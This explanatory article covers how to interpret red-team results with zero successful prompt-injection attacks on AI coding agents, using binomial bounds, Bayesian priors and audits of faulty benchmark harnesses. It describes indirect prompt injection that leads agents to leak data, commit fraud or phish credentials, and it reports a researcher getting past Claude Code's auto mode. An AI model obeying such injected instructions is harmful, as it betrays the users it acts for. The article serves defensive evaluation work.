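# Interpreting a red-team result of zero successful attacks

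## What a count of zero successful attacks measures

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system, with its owner's consent, to find its weaknesses before a real attacker does. AI developers red-team new models and products and often publish the percentage of attacks that worked. Some of these percentages are now zero. A zero from a finite test does not establish that attacks never work, since a longer or different test might have turned up a success. Medicine faced the same problem when early drug approvals treated the absence of adverse events in small trials as evidence of safety, as Kaur recounts in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026). Failures such as thalidomide then led to a requirement for trials large enough to detect the harm in question.

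### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced that its coding agent, Claude Code, would soon run in "auto mode" by default. An agent is a language model that can act for its user by reading files, running commands and opening web pages. The announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), includes results from a test that Anthropic commissioned from an outside firm, Trajectory Labs.

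The test covered indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, hoping the agent will obey it as if it came from the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes auto mode, in which automatic checks approve actions in place of the user. A probe scans incoming material for injected instructions, and a classifier blocks outgoing actions that look dangerous or that the user did not authorise.

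Trajectory Labs tested each model on 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, running each scenario 10 times for a total of 720 attempts per model. An attempt counted as a success if the agent took an action that, outside a test, would be irreversible and could harm the user, such as leaking sensitive data, committing financial fraud or phishing for credentials. The attacks had been optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that is not in the results, so every model tested faced attacks developed on a different one. Every model used the same browser connection, a thin layer that Trajectory Labs had built over common Chrome functions. The test therefore excluded the safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's own browser extensions, and Anthropic advises readers to treat the figures as measuring the underlying model, not everything that might protect a real deployment.

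None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the company's coding agent Codex, succeeded in 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%) with Codex's automatic review switched on and in 137 of 720 (19.03%) with full access.

With auto mode off and no other safeguard in place, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average. That rate fits two successes in 2,160 attempts, or three models at 720 attempts each. If the average arose this way, at least one of the three models had no successful attacks in 720 attempts even without auto mode. The published zero then mainly reflects the models' own resistance to these particular attacks and is weak evidence of how much auto mode adds.

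### Attempts, scenarios and judges

An attempt is one run of one attack against the system under test, scored as success or failure. A scenario is a test situation with a task for the agent and a goal for the attacker. A tester may make many attempts on the same scenario. The suite is the set of all scenarios and attacks.

The judge is the person, fixed rule, program or other language model that decides whether an attempt succeeded. In one of Anthropic's browser tests, the judge is a program inside the test environment that checks whether the injection achieved the attacker's aim. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the judge from the criterion, which is what the testers care about and what the judge detects imperfectly.

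Tests define a successful attack differently, so the meaning of a zero depends on the test. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. An attack counted as a success only if it produced the harmful action and also passed a test of concealment. In the injection test that the security firm Gray Swan ran for the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), an attack only had to accomplish its assigned objective. Trajectory Labs' criterion is based on harm to the user. Anthropic's article gives that criterion but does not describe the judge that applied it.

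### Zero per cent of what

The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of attempts in which the attack succeeds. Many publications use the same name for the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. When the number of attempts per scenario is fixed at k, this second quantity is the ASR@k. The two can lie far apart, as results for Claude Opus 5 (with extended thinking) show in the system card that Anthropic published for the model:

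| Test | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, no added safeguards | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Computer use, no added safeguards | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |
| Browser use, no added safeguards | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |
| Browser use, auto mode | 10 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

The coding and computer-use tests have almost the same attack success rate per attempt, but a persistent attacker got through in about a third of the coding scenarios and in only one computer-use scenario. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. When Anthropic added injection probes to a different model, Claude Mythos 5, the coding success rate per attempt fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one successful attack rose from 8 to 11 of 40.

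The choice of k, the number of attempts allowed, matters as much. On a benchmark that Anthropic built with Gray Swan and others, an attacker had a 0.2% chance of breaking Opus 5 in one attempt and a 2.0% chance within fifteen. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison of two attack methods with success rates of 89% and 31%. The first rate counted the best of 392 responses per request, while the second allowed only one response. If a request has a 1% chance of working on each try, it has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent tries.

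When no attack succeeds, the observed success rates per attempt and per scenario are both zero, although the underlying rates still differ. If all 720 attempts across 72 scenarios failed, the observed ASR@k is zero for every k up to 10. But if one attempt in a thousand succeeds on average and attempts are independent, ASR@10 is about 1%. A reader who mistakes the per-attempt rate for the per-scenario rate is therefore off by a factor of about ten.

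Some disclosures don't give enough information to calculate the rate of harm per response, which is closer to what users experience than the rate per prompt. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for the much older Claude 2, which recorded four harmful cases among 328 prompts. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't say how many of those responses were harmful.

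### The observed rate and the underlying rate

The observed rate is zero out of 720. It describes a particular set of runs in July 2026 and is indisputable if the scoring was right. Most readers want to know the underlying rate, which is unknown. It is the share of attempts that would succeed if the testers kept making the same sort of attempts indefinitely.

If attacks on a system succeed at an underlying rate of 0.1%, or one per thousand attempts, the expected number of successes in 720 attempts is 0.72. Each attempt fails with probability 0.999, so the probability that 720 independent attempts all fail is 0.999^720, or about 0.49. At an underlying rate of 0.01%, all 720 would fail in 93% of tests, and at 1%, in fewer than one test in a thousand. Zero successes in 720 attempts is therefore good evidence against a rate of 1% but almost no evidence against a rate of 0.01%. Smaller test suites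 are worse at distinguishing between rates. Kaur calculates that at a rate of 0.1%, a system would show zero successes 59.4% of the time in 520 attempts and 77.9% of the time in 250.

The 49% is the probability of seeing no success if the rate is 0.1%. This differs from the probability that the rate is 0.1% given that no success appeared, which also depends on how plausible various rates were before the test.

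The usual error bar is uninformative when no attacks succeed. Analysts commonly calculate the standard error of a proportion as the square root of r(1 − r)/n, where r is the observed rate and n is the number of attempts. This is zero whenever r is zero, regardless of n. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) cite this zero as a sign that the formula, which relies on the central limit theorem, is unsuitable for small tests or extreme results. Better methods give an upper bound, the highest underlying rate still compatible with the data at a chosen level of confidence. The simplest is the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of attempts. For 720 independent attempts, the bound is roughly 0.4%.

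### The binomial model

The calculation with 0.999 is a case of the binomial model, the standard description of repeated yes-or-no trials. If each of n attempts succeeds with probability p, the probability of exactly k successes is

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k attempts succeed. For k = 0 everything but the last factor equals one, which leaves (1 − p)^n. The formula holds under three assumptions: the rate is constant, the attempts are independent, and the scoring is correct.

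A constant rate means p is the same for every attempt. Real suites mix easy and hard scenarios, and the computer-use test in the table is an extreme case, with all its successes in one of fourteen scenarios. The model can still hold if p is the average over a large population of scenarios and the testers draw scenarios from it at random, attempting each one once.

Attempts are independent if, once p is known, the outcome of one doesn't help predict the outcome of another. Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times, and runs of the same scenario tend to turn out alike, so the 720 attempts may provide only as much evidence as a considerably smaller number of independent ones.

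Correct scoring means that the judge records every real success and nothing else. Chouldechova and colleagues write the rate that a test will record, on average, as

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where α is the true rate, TPR (the true positive rate, or sensitivity) is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR (the false positive rate) is the share of failures that it wrongly records as successes. When the count is zero, false positives drop out of the discussion, because the judge recorded no positives of any kind. Missed successes remain. A judge that catches 80% of them and raises no false alarms turns a true rate of 0.5% into a recorded 0.4%, and a judge that has stopped working returns 0 of 720 for any system whatever.

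Even if all of this holds, p is only the success rate of attacks like the tested ones. Applying it to other attacks requires assuming that the suite resembles a random sample from the attack distribution, the population of attacks that the reader cares about. The 720 outcomes cannot confirm this assumption. Kaur argues that a success rate describes a model only in combination with the attack method, the scoring rule, the threat model (the attacker's assumed aims and powers) and the sampling method, so changing any of these can change the rate even if the model stays the same.

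Other figures in Anthropic's announcement support this. Auto mode's classifier missed 7% of synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and auto mode let through 11% of a set of dangerous commands in a study with paid testers. These figures are consistent with the zero. They measure how often the check fails to stop a dangerous action that reaches it, whereas an injection in the Trajectory Labs test first had to get the model to follow it and then get past the check.

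### Three claims behind one number

People use a zero to support three different claims: that no attempt succeeded, that the success rate of such attacks on this system is low, and that the system is robust. Chouldechova and colleagues would class these as descriptive, inferential and evaluative, respectively. The descriptive claim requires only honest records and correct scoring. The inferential claim requires the binomial model or something better, and it should include a number, since "low" might mean 1% or 0.001%. The evaluative claim also requires reasons to think that the tested attacks cover what a capable attacker would try and that the success criterion captures the harms that matter.

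The Trajectory Labs result was interpreted in all three ways within about a day. Anthropic's article makes the descriptive statement that no attack succeeded, under a heading about auto mode reducing the risk of prompt injection, and adds near the end that auto mode "does not eliminate risk". On social media, a member of the Claude Code team suggested that the article should have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta". The trifecta is the dangerous combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out, and defeating it would be robustness in the full sense. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who quoted the remark on 8 August, wrote that he would love to believe it but wanted more independent confirmation. He also sketched an attack through a malicious software package that he doubted any version of auto mode could stop. On 27 August, Willison reported that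 the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found a way past auto mode, which did not make the count of 0 in 720 any less accurate.

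## Calculating the upper bound

When no attack has succeeded, the upper bound follows from one term of the binomial model, the probability that all n attempts fail:

(1 − p)^n.

The probability of a clean result falls as the success rate p rises. The analyst picks a threshold, usually 5% (for 95% confidence), and finds the success rate at which this probability equals the threshold. The analyst rules out higher rates because they would make a clean result even less likely.

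### Deriving the exact bound and the rule of three

Setting the probability of zero successes to 0.05 gives

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking the nth root of both sides gives 1 − p = 0.05^(1/n), and therefore

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 720 attempts, the exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/720) = 1 − 0.99585, or 0.415%. "Exact" refers only to the arithmetic. If the attempts are not independent or the scoring is faulty, this bound is no more reliable than an approximate one.

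The rule of three comes from taking logarithms of the same equation: n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So n × p is about 2.996, and rounding gives

p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 in the rule is therefore the negative logarithm of 0.05, and a different confidence level needs a different constant:

| Confidence | Approximate bound | Exact bound for 0 of 720 |
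|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.3/n | 0.319% |
| 95% | 3.0/n | 0.415% |
| 99% | 4.6/n | 0.638% |
| 99.5% | 5.3/n | 0.733% |

Moving from 95% to 99% confidence raises the bound by about half. The choice of level is a convention that varies by field. *Reliability-Confidence Combinations for Small-Sample Tests of Aerospace Ordnance Items*, a Jet Propulsion Laboratory report, found confidence levels of around 70% satisfactory for components when engineers combine the component results into an estimate for a whole system. At 70% the constant is only 1.2, so readers can't interpret a bound without knowing its confidence level.

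The exact method also works when some attacks succeed. With x successes in n attempts, the 95% bound is the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and n − x, as Scholz (2007) shows in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial*. In the statistical language R, this is `qbeta(0.95, x + 1, n − x)`. One success in 720 attempts would raise the bound from 0.415% to 0.66%.

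### When the approximation is good enough

| Attempts (n) | Exact bound | 3/n | Overstatement by 3/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 16% |
| 30 | 9.50% | 10% | 5.2% |
| 72 | 4.08% | 4.17% | 2.2% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 1.6% |
| 720 | 0.415% | 0.417% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.300% | 0.3% |

The last column gives the error relative to the exact bound. The 3/n rule always overstates the bound, so it never makes a system look safer than the exact method would. The recommended minimum number of trials depends on how much error is acceptable. Scholz recommends the rule for about 100 trials or more, while Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it for more than 30. For several hundred attempts, the error is trivial compared with any doubt about independence or scoring. For ten or twenty, the exact bound is worth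 calculating.

For small tests, 3/(n + 1.7) is a better shortcut than 3/n. The statistician Richard Browne proposed it in *Letters to the Editor* (Browne, Eddings and colleagues, 2002), and it stays within about 1% of the exact bound for three or more attempts. His letter misstated the exact formula as 1 − 0.95^(1/n), with 0.95 in place of 0.05, and the reply printed beside it pointed out the error. For 720 attempts, the wrong formula gives 0.007%, which is 58 times too low. Comparing the result with 3/n reveals this mistake.

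### Origins of the rule

Clopper and Pearson published the exact method for any number of successes in 1934, and statisticians still call the resulting intervals Clopper-Pearson intervals. In 1981 the statistician Thomas Louis published a short note on the special case of no successes. The shortcut for that case became widely known through Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 article in the Journal of the American Medical Association, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Their examples included a surgeon with a perfect record, a vaccine trial without major side effects and an airline that had never had a fatal crash.

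Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, retell one of the article's cases. Radiologists inject a contrast agent to make tissue visible in a scan, and the standard agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A report on a new agent describes 167 patients and no reactions. By the rule of three, the new agent's reaction rate could be as high as 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the standard agent's rate. An agent as risky as the standard one would produce no reactions among 167 patients 78% of the time, so the clean record is no reason to think the new agent is safer.

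Eypasch and colleagues presented the rule to surgeons in 1995. Their article recounts that some surgeons performing the newly popular endoscopic operations were claiming zero mortality in their series. They called 3/n the "maximum risk", which is too strong because a rate above the bound remains possible. Two years later, Jovanovic and Levy examined the rule's derivation and its accuracy in small samples, and derived Bayesian versions, which start from what was believed about the rate before the test.

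### Other methods at zero successes

Statistical software offers several intervals for a proportion, and they give different results when there are zero successes. The table applies the main ones to 0 successes in 72 independent attempts. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, so 72 would be the right sample size if the repeats added no information. In the table, z is the cut-off on the normal curve, which is 1.645 for a one-sided 95% bound and 1.96 for a two-sided 95% interval.

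| Method | Upper limit at zero successes | For n = 72 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald (textbook normal) | 0 | 0% |
| Exact, one-sided | 1 − 0.05^(1/n), about 3/n | 4.08% |
| Clopper-Pearson, two-sided | 1 − 0.025^(1/n), about 3.7/n | 4.99% |
| Wilson, one-sided | z²/(n + z²), about 2.7/n | 3.62% |
| Wilson, two-sided | z²/(n + z²), about 3.8/n | 5.07% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1)), about 3/n | 4.02% |
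| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | about 1.9/n | 2.6% |

The Wald interval is the observed rate plus or minus z standard errors. With zero successes, the standard error is 0, so the interval runs from 0 to 0. The method is also unreliable when a few attacks succeed. Brown, Cai and DasGupta calculated how often a nominal 95% Wald interval contains a true rate of 0.5% in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (2001). It does so 94.5% of the time with 591 trials, but only 79.2% of the time with 592. More data can make the interval less reliable, so the usual advice to check that the sample is "large enough" gives little protection.

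#### One-sided and two-sided limits

A two-sided 95% interval normally allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. With zero successes, the lower limit is 0 and the true rate can't be below it, so error is possible only at the upper end. *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero*, a page in the manual for GraphPad's statistics software, notes that the "95%" interval therefore gives 97.5% confidence. Its upper limit is about 3.7/n, nearly a quarter higher than the one-sided bound. Both bounds are correct, but if a table gives 4.1% for one system and 5.0% for another, the difference may come only from the analysts' software settings. A report should therefore state which bound it uses. The one-sided bound suits a result of zero better because only the upper limit is needed.

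#### The Wilson interval

The Wilson interval avoids Wald's collapse by using the standard error that the system would have at the candidate rate p, in place of the standard error at the observed rate. With zero successes, the upper limit is the p that lies exactly z of these standard errors above zero:

p = z × √(p(1 − p)/n).

Squaring both sides and dividing by p gives p = z²(1 − p)/n, which rearranges to z²/(n + z²).

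The one-sided form gives an upper bound of 3.62% for 72 attempts, below the exact bound of 4.08%. If the true rate were 3.62%, there would be a 7% chance that all 72 attempts fail, so the nominal 95% bound is actually a 93% bound. The bound is too low because the normal curve is symmetric, while the distribution of a rare event's count is lopsided.

Brown and colleagues recommend Wilson intervals, or Bayesian intervals with the Jeffreys prior, for samples of up to 40. For larger samples they prefer the simpler Agresti-Coull interval, which adds two imaginary successes and two imaginary failures before applying the Wald formula. For 0 of 72, this gives an upper limit of about 6.2%. These recommendations are for two-sided intervals across the whole range of rates, where an error at one end can offset an error at the other. *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion*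 (Liu and Kott, 2009) shows that good two-sided methods can fail as one-sided ones. In its calculations for samples of 30, the Clopper-Pearson bound always contained the true rate at least 95% of the time, while the Jeffreys bound's coverage fell well below 95% for some rates close to zero.

#### The case for the exact bound

Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, describes a choice between the exact interval, which reaches the stated confidence at every possible rate, and a shorter one that reaches it only on average. Reaching it on average is reasonable for an opinion poll, but Scholz prefers the exact method for rare accidents and treats any excess caution as a bonus. The same reasoning applies to attacks that could leak a user's data. At zero successes, the exact formula is also short enough to type into a calculator, so convenience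 is no reason to use the alternatives. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, found that none of the other popular frequentist methods leads to 3/n, so an analyst who quotes the rule of three is already using the one-sided exact bound.

### Bayesian bounds

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution expressing what the analyst believes about *p* before the test. Multiplying the prior by the probability of the data and rescaling gives the posterior, the updated belief. Analysts usually choose a beta distribution as the prior because it makes the update simple. After *n* failed attacks, a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior becomes a Beta(*a*, *b* + *n*) posterior. The prior has the same weight as *a* + *b* earlier attempts of which *a* succeeded, though *a* and *b* don't have to be whole numbers.

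Under the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), all success rates from 0 to 100% are equally plausible. After n attempts without success, the posterior probability that the rate exceeds u is (1 − u)^(n + 1). Setting this probability to 0.05 and solving for u gives the exact method's bound for n + 1 attempts, so the two methods almost agree.

*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) gives a practical example from a nuclear reactor's software-based protection system. Engineers wanted 99% confidence that it would fail on fewer than one in a thousand demands to shut the reactor down. The frequentist calculation required 4,603 simulated demands without a failure, and the Bayesian one with a uniform prior required 4,602.

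The posterior mean under the uniform prior is 1/(n + 2) after n failed attempts (Laplace's rule of succession). This is the probability that the next attempt succeeds, which is 1.35% after 72 failed attempts and 0.14% after 720.

The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), is another standard choice for an analyst who claims no prior knowledge. It puts more weight on rates near 0 and 100% than on rates in between. Its 95% bound at zero successes is about 1.9/n, roughly a third lower than the rule of three. If the true rate equaled that bound, there would be about a 15% chance that all n attempts would fail, so a frequentist would call it an 85% bound.

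#### Why the prior matters most at zero

The choice between the uniform and Jeffreys priors hardly matters when there are many successes. Against Codex with automatic review, 42 of 720 attacks succeeded. The posterior mean is 43/722, or 5.96%, with the uniform prior and 42.5/721, or 5.89%, with the Jeffreys prior. With zero successes in 720 attempts, the posterior means are 1/722 and 0.5/721, so the first is about twice the second, because the numerator comes entirely from the prior.

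Clean results also barely distinguish between very low success rates, so the posterior in this region has almost the same shape as the prior. The uniform prior assigns a probability of 0.1% to rates below 0.1%, while the Jeffreys prior assigns 2%.

For the contrast agent, Winkler and colleagues varied a between 0 and 1 in a Beta(a, a) prior, a range that includes the usual "noninformative" choices. The 95% bound for the same 167 patients ranged from 1.8% down to values arbitrarily close to zero. They concluded that such priors are informative when the count is zero, and that an analysis based on one of them can't be called objective. They also noted that every symmetric prior places half its probability on rates above 50%, which nobody would believe of a contrast agent.

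Tuyl and colleagues drew a different conclusion from the same sensitivity. Among the common noninformative priors, only the uniform prior and one proposed by Zellner agree with the rule of three, and they treat this as a reason to prefer the uniform prior. *On the Certainty of an Inductive Inference* (2024), by the same three authors, takes up an older idea, which it traces to Jeffreys, that the prior may need to reserve some probability for a rate of exactly zero. If an analyst gives a 50% probability to the attacks never working and spreads the other 50% uniformly over the possible success rates, 72 failed attempts raise the probability of "never" to 73/74, or 98.6%, and the 95% upper bound becomes zero. Anyone who wants to use such a prior for a language model needs a strong argument that success is impossible, because the bound of zero depends far more on the prior than on the 72 attempts.

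#### Using real prior information

Winkler and colleagues favour a prior based on what the analyst knows. For the new contrast agent, they centred it on the old agent's rate of 0.15% and assumed a 95% chance that the new rate was below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, the 95% upper bound was 0.11%, a sixteenth of the rule-of-three figure. In reply to a letter, they advised analysts to publish results under several reasonable priors so that readers can see how much the results depend on the prior.

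In Jovanovic and Levy's simpler version, a Beta(1, b) prior gives a bound of about 3/(n + b), so the prior acts like b extra attempts that all failed. If a developer set b to 200 based on tests of an earlier model, 0 successes in 72 attempts would give a bound of 1.1% instead of 4.1%. Whether the earlier tests deserve that much weight depends on how similar the two models and the attacks are, which can't be determined from the new test. Winkler and colleagues add that fixing the first parameter at 1 is arbitrary.

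Software engineers face the same problem when a program passes every random test. Miller, Morell and colleagues (1992), in *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures*, derived formulas for this case. The formulas require a prior and an input distribution, which is how often each kind of input occurs in use. If the assumptions about use change, the analyst can adjust the estimate without repeating the tests. In red teaming, the attack distribution replaces the input distribution, and analysts usually know much less about it.

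A developer benefits from reporting a low upper bound and could get one by choosing a favourable prior. The exact bound doesn't use a prior, so it is the safer headline figure for a published result. An informative prior is more useful for internal decisions, where the people relying on the estimate can question each assumption.

### What 95% confidence means

For 0 successes in 720 independent attempts, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 0.415%. If the true rate were 0.415% or higher, at most one test in twenty of this size would end without a success. The true rate is fixed, but the bound varies by chance from test to test. As Littlewood and Wright explain, 95% is the proportion of these possible bounds that will exceed the true rate.

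The 95% confidence level describes how often the method gives a correct bound, not the probability that this system's true rate is below 0.415%. Suppose testers run 720 attempts on each of 100 models, all with a true rate of 0.5%. About three models will show no successes, and each will receive a bound of 0.415%, which is too low. The other 97 will show at least one success and receive correct bounds of 0.66% or more. The method is right for 97% of the models, which is above its 95% confidence level, but it is wrong for every model with no successes, so if testers publish only those results, every published bound will be wrong.

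If all 100 models had a true success rate of 0.1%, about 49 would show no successes and every bound would be right. As Scholz points out, zero successes gives the lowest possible bound, so any true rate below that bound is always covered. How often the bound from a published zero is too low therefore depends on the mix of systems that testers examine, which is prior information. A uniform prior turns the bound into a probability statement with nearly the same number, but only for someone who accepts that prior.

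The guarantee also assumes that the testers report the result whatever it is. Littlewood and Wright observe that a system given the same test repeatedly will eventually pass, regardless of its true failure rate. If the true rate is 0.415%, each run of 720 attempts has a 5% chance of producing no successful attacks, and the chance that at least one of 14 runs produces none is above one half. A developer who publishes only a run with no successes can't claim 95% confidence in the resulting bound.

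When several systems each get their own 95% bound, confidence that all the bounds hold can be lower than 95%. Three Claude models each had no successful attacks in 720 attempts, which gives each a 95% bound of 0.415% if the attempts were independent. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 15%. For 95% confidence that all three bounds hold, the analyst can divide the 5% by three and calculate −ln(0.05/3)/720, which gives a bound of 0.57% for each model.

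Some statisticians prefer to compare how probable the result is at different true rates, which requires neither imaginary repetitions nor a prior. Zero successes are most probable if the true rate is zero, and 20 times less probable if it equals the exact 95% upper bound. In the 2002 letters, Wesley Eddings recommended reporting such ratios directly and mentioned 8 and 32 as typical choices. For 72 attempts, these correspond to upper limits of 2.8% and 4.7%. Winkler replied that this was a good idea but that the ratios don't give the probability a decision-maker needs. Under any of these interpretations, the 5% allows only for chance, not for faulty scoring or untested attacks.

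### Why the bound is not an estimate

A bound of 0.415% is not an estimate of the attack success rate, because running twice as many attempts without a success would halve the bound even if the system stayed the same. For the same reason, bounds are a poor way to rank systems with no successful attacks. If one system was tested with 72 attempts and another with 720, the second has a bound about ten times lower because it was tested more, and the first may well be more secure.

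Someone who needs a single best guess has several options, all lower than the upper bound. The observed rate is zero, but Scholz considers that too strong, since it would mean that no attack of this sort could ever succeed. A common compromise is to assume that the next attempt would have succeeded, which gives 1/(n + 1), or 0.14% for 720 attempts. Scholz calculates that, as an upper bound, this figure would have only 63% confidence. Laplace's rule gives practically the same estimate, and the Jeffreys prior gives half of it.

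Using an upper bound where a calculation calls for an estimate can cause harm. Winkler and colleagues describe a case from the family of one of them. A newborn, Casey, was the first to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme that had produced about 13,000 correct negatives and no false positives. The disorder affects one child in 250,000. By the rule of three, the false-positive rate could be as high as 3/13,000. Treating that bound as the actual rate gives Casey just under a 2% chance of having the disorder, while treating the rate as zero makes the disorder certain. With a prior based on medical advice, Winkler and colleagues estimated the false-positive rate at 1 in 14,000 and the probability of disease at 5.3%, about three times the probability calculated from the bound.

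Adding or multiplying bounds also distorts the result. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining rule-of-three figures compounds their pessimism beyond the intended 5%. Suppose two types of attack each fail in all 100 attempts. The upper bound on each success rate is 3%, so adding the bounds gives 6% for the sum of the rates. Under uniform priors, the probability that the sum exceeds 6% is less than 2%, which makes this limit much more cautious than the intended 5%.

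The bound can also be too optimistic when used to predict the number of successes in further testing. It limits the average number, and the actual number varies around that average. In a second run of 720 attempts, a success rate at the bound would produce three successes on average. Tuyl and colleagues criticise the common inference that three is therefore a reasonable upper limit for the count itself. With a uniform prior, the probability of more than three successes in a second large test of the same size is about 6%, and they suggest a "Rule of Four" for this purpose.

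Littlewood and Wright raise a more serious objection to treating the bound as a worst case. In the reactor example, 99% confidence in a failure rate below one in a thousand leaves a 1% chance of a higher rate. That rate could be just above one in a thousand or it could be 50%, with very different consequences. Littlewood and Wright call it "dangerously misleading" to proceed as though the failure rate were one in a thousand.

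## Checking that the attacks ran and were scored correctly

The upper bound assumes that each of the n attempts could have ended in a recorded success, but faults in the test can make that impossible. The attack text may never reach the model, or the test environment may lack something the attacker's goal requires. The agent may break down before it meets the attack, the scoring software may be unable to parse the agent's output, or the judge may overlook a success. In the results, each of these faults looks like an attack the system resisted, and running more attempts doesn't remove them.

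### Shaw's audit of a benchmark

Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, audited an indirect prompt injection benchmark with 43 attack scenarios. In each one, the harness (the software that sets up the scenario, runs the agent and scores the result) should have placed a payload, the attacker's text, somewhere the agent would read it. But it inserted the payload only if a free-text field describing the data source matched one of four fixed strings, and it gave no warning when the field didn't match. As a result, 39 of the 43 payloads never reached the agent. The harness still ran those scenarios with the shared environment's default content and counted each one as an attack trial.

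The harness also scored attacks incorrectly. It recorded a success whenever the agent used a tool that the attacker wanted it to use, whatever the agent did with it. Many of the users' own tasks needed the same tools, so an agent that ignored the injection and ran the user's database query could count as compromised. Shaw scored 258 recorded attack runs by tool name and got an ASR of 21.7%. Scoring the same runs by the arguments of each call, such as the recipient's address in an email, gave 1.2%. The tool-name method had misclassified 53 runs.

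The small open model Llama 3.1 8B had a reported ASR of 62.8% on the old harness, but none of the 43 attacks succeeded on Shaw's corrected one. The agent opened the material containing the payload in 41 of them and finished the legitimate part of the task 72% of the time, so incompetence doesn't explain the result. With 41 attempts, the exact upper bound on the ASR is 7.0%. Shaw adds that the payloads were subtle and not adapted to the model, and that the result doesn't show that the model is safe.

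Some of these defects inflate the ASR and can't hide a success. An agent that carries out an attack has to use the attacker's tool, so tool-name scoring always counts it. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, found another such defect in Agent Security Bench. The benchmark forced attacker-controlled tools into the agent's selection and counted any use of them as a successful attack. When they let the agent choose its own tools, the ASR fell from 73.58% to 9.25%.

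Missing payloads can produce a false zero, but in the benchmark that Shaw audited, false successes hid the missing payloads. A tester who fixed only the scoring could have measured a success rate near zero even though the suite had delivered only four of its attacks. With 43 independent attempts and no successes, the exact 95% upper bound on the success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/43), or 6.7%. If only four attacks are delivered, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or 53%.

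### Where an attack can stop

An agent may never read a payload, even one that was placed correctly. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) tested payloads at five points in a sequence of tool calls, using 20 scenarios. No attack succeeded at the fourth or fifth point. An agent that finishes its task in two calls never reads a payload placed in the fourth, so these zeros may be due to short tasks as much as to resistance.

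Agents can also fail a task before they encounter the attack. *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 356 tasks involving real tools such as a browser and a file system. According to the study's judge, the agents failed 35% to 49% of the tasks before encountering anything unsafe, typically because they couldn't log in, navigate a website or use a tool correctly. An attack that relies on the agent altering a file, for example, can't succeed if the agent can't download the file. A zero that results from such failures may not hold after an upgrade, because a more capable model may get far enough to encounter the attack.

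Sometimes the surrounding infrastructure cuts an attack short. In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026), a scanner missed three expected vulnerabilities because a limit on requests per IP address stopped its multi-step probes. A real attacker could get around the limit by waiting or using several addresses.

Parsing failures are easy to mistake for security. Before the security tests, Shaw gave each model ten trivial tasks that needed a tool. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B failed all ten because it wrote free-form text instead of the structured tool call the harness required. No injection could make this model send an email in that harness, so Shaw classed its security as unmeasurable.

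Researchers differ in how they count such runs when they calculate an ASR. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate phone apps, leaves out runs in which the agent never reached the injection. *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit that turns ordinary agent benchmarks into injection tests, reports two rates. The net ASR keeps every attack in the denominator, while the effective ASR drops attacks shown never to have reached their position. Both rates count crashed runs as failures.

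When no attacks succeed, the measured success rate is zero whether or not invalid attempts are counted, but excluding them raises the upper bound on the true rate. If 40% of 720 attempts ended before the agent encountered the attack, 432 remain and the bound rises from 0.415% to 0.69%. The n used to calculate the bound should include only attempts in which the payload entered the system under test and the judge returned a verdict. An attempt still counts if one of the system's own filters removed the payload, because the filter is part of what the test measures.

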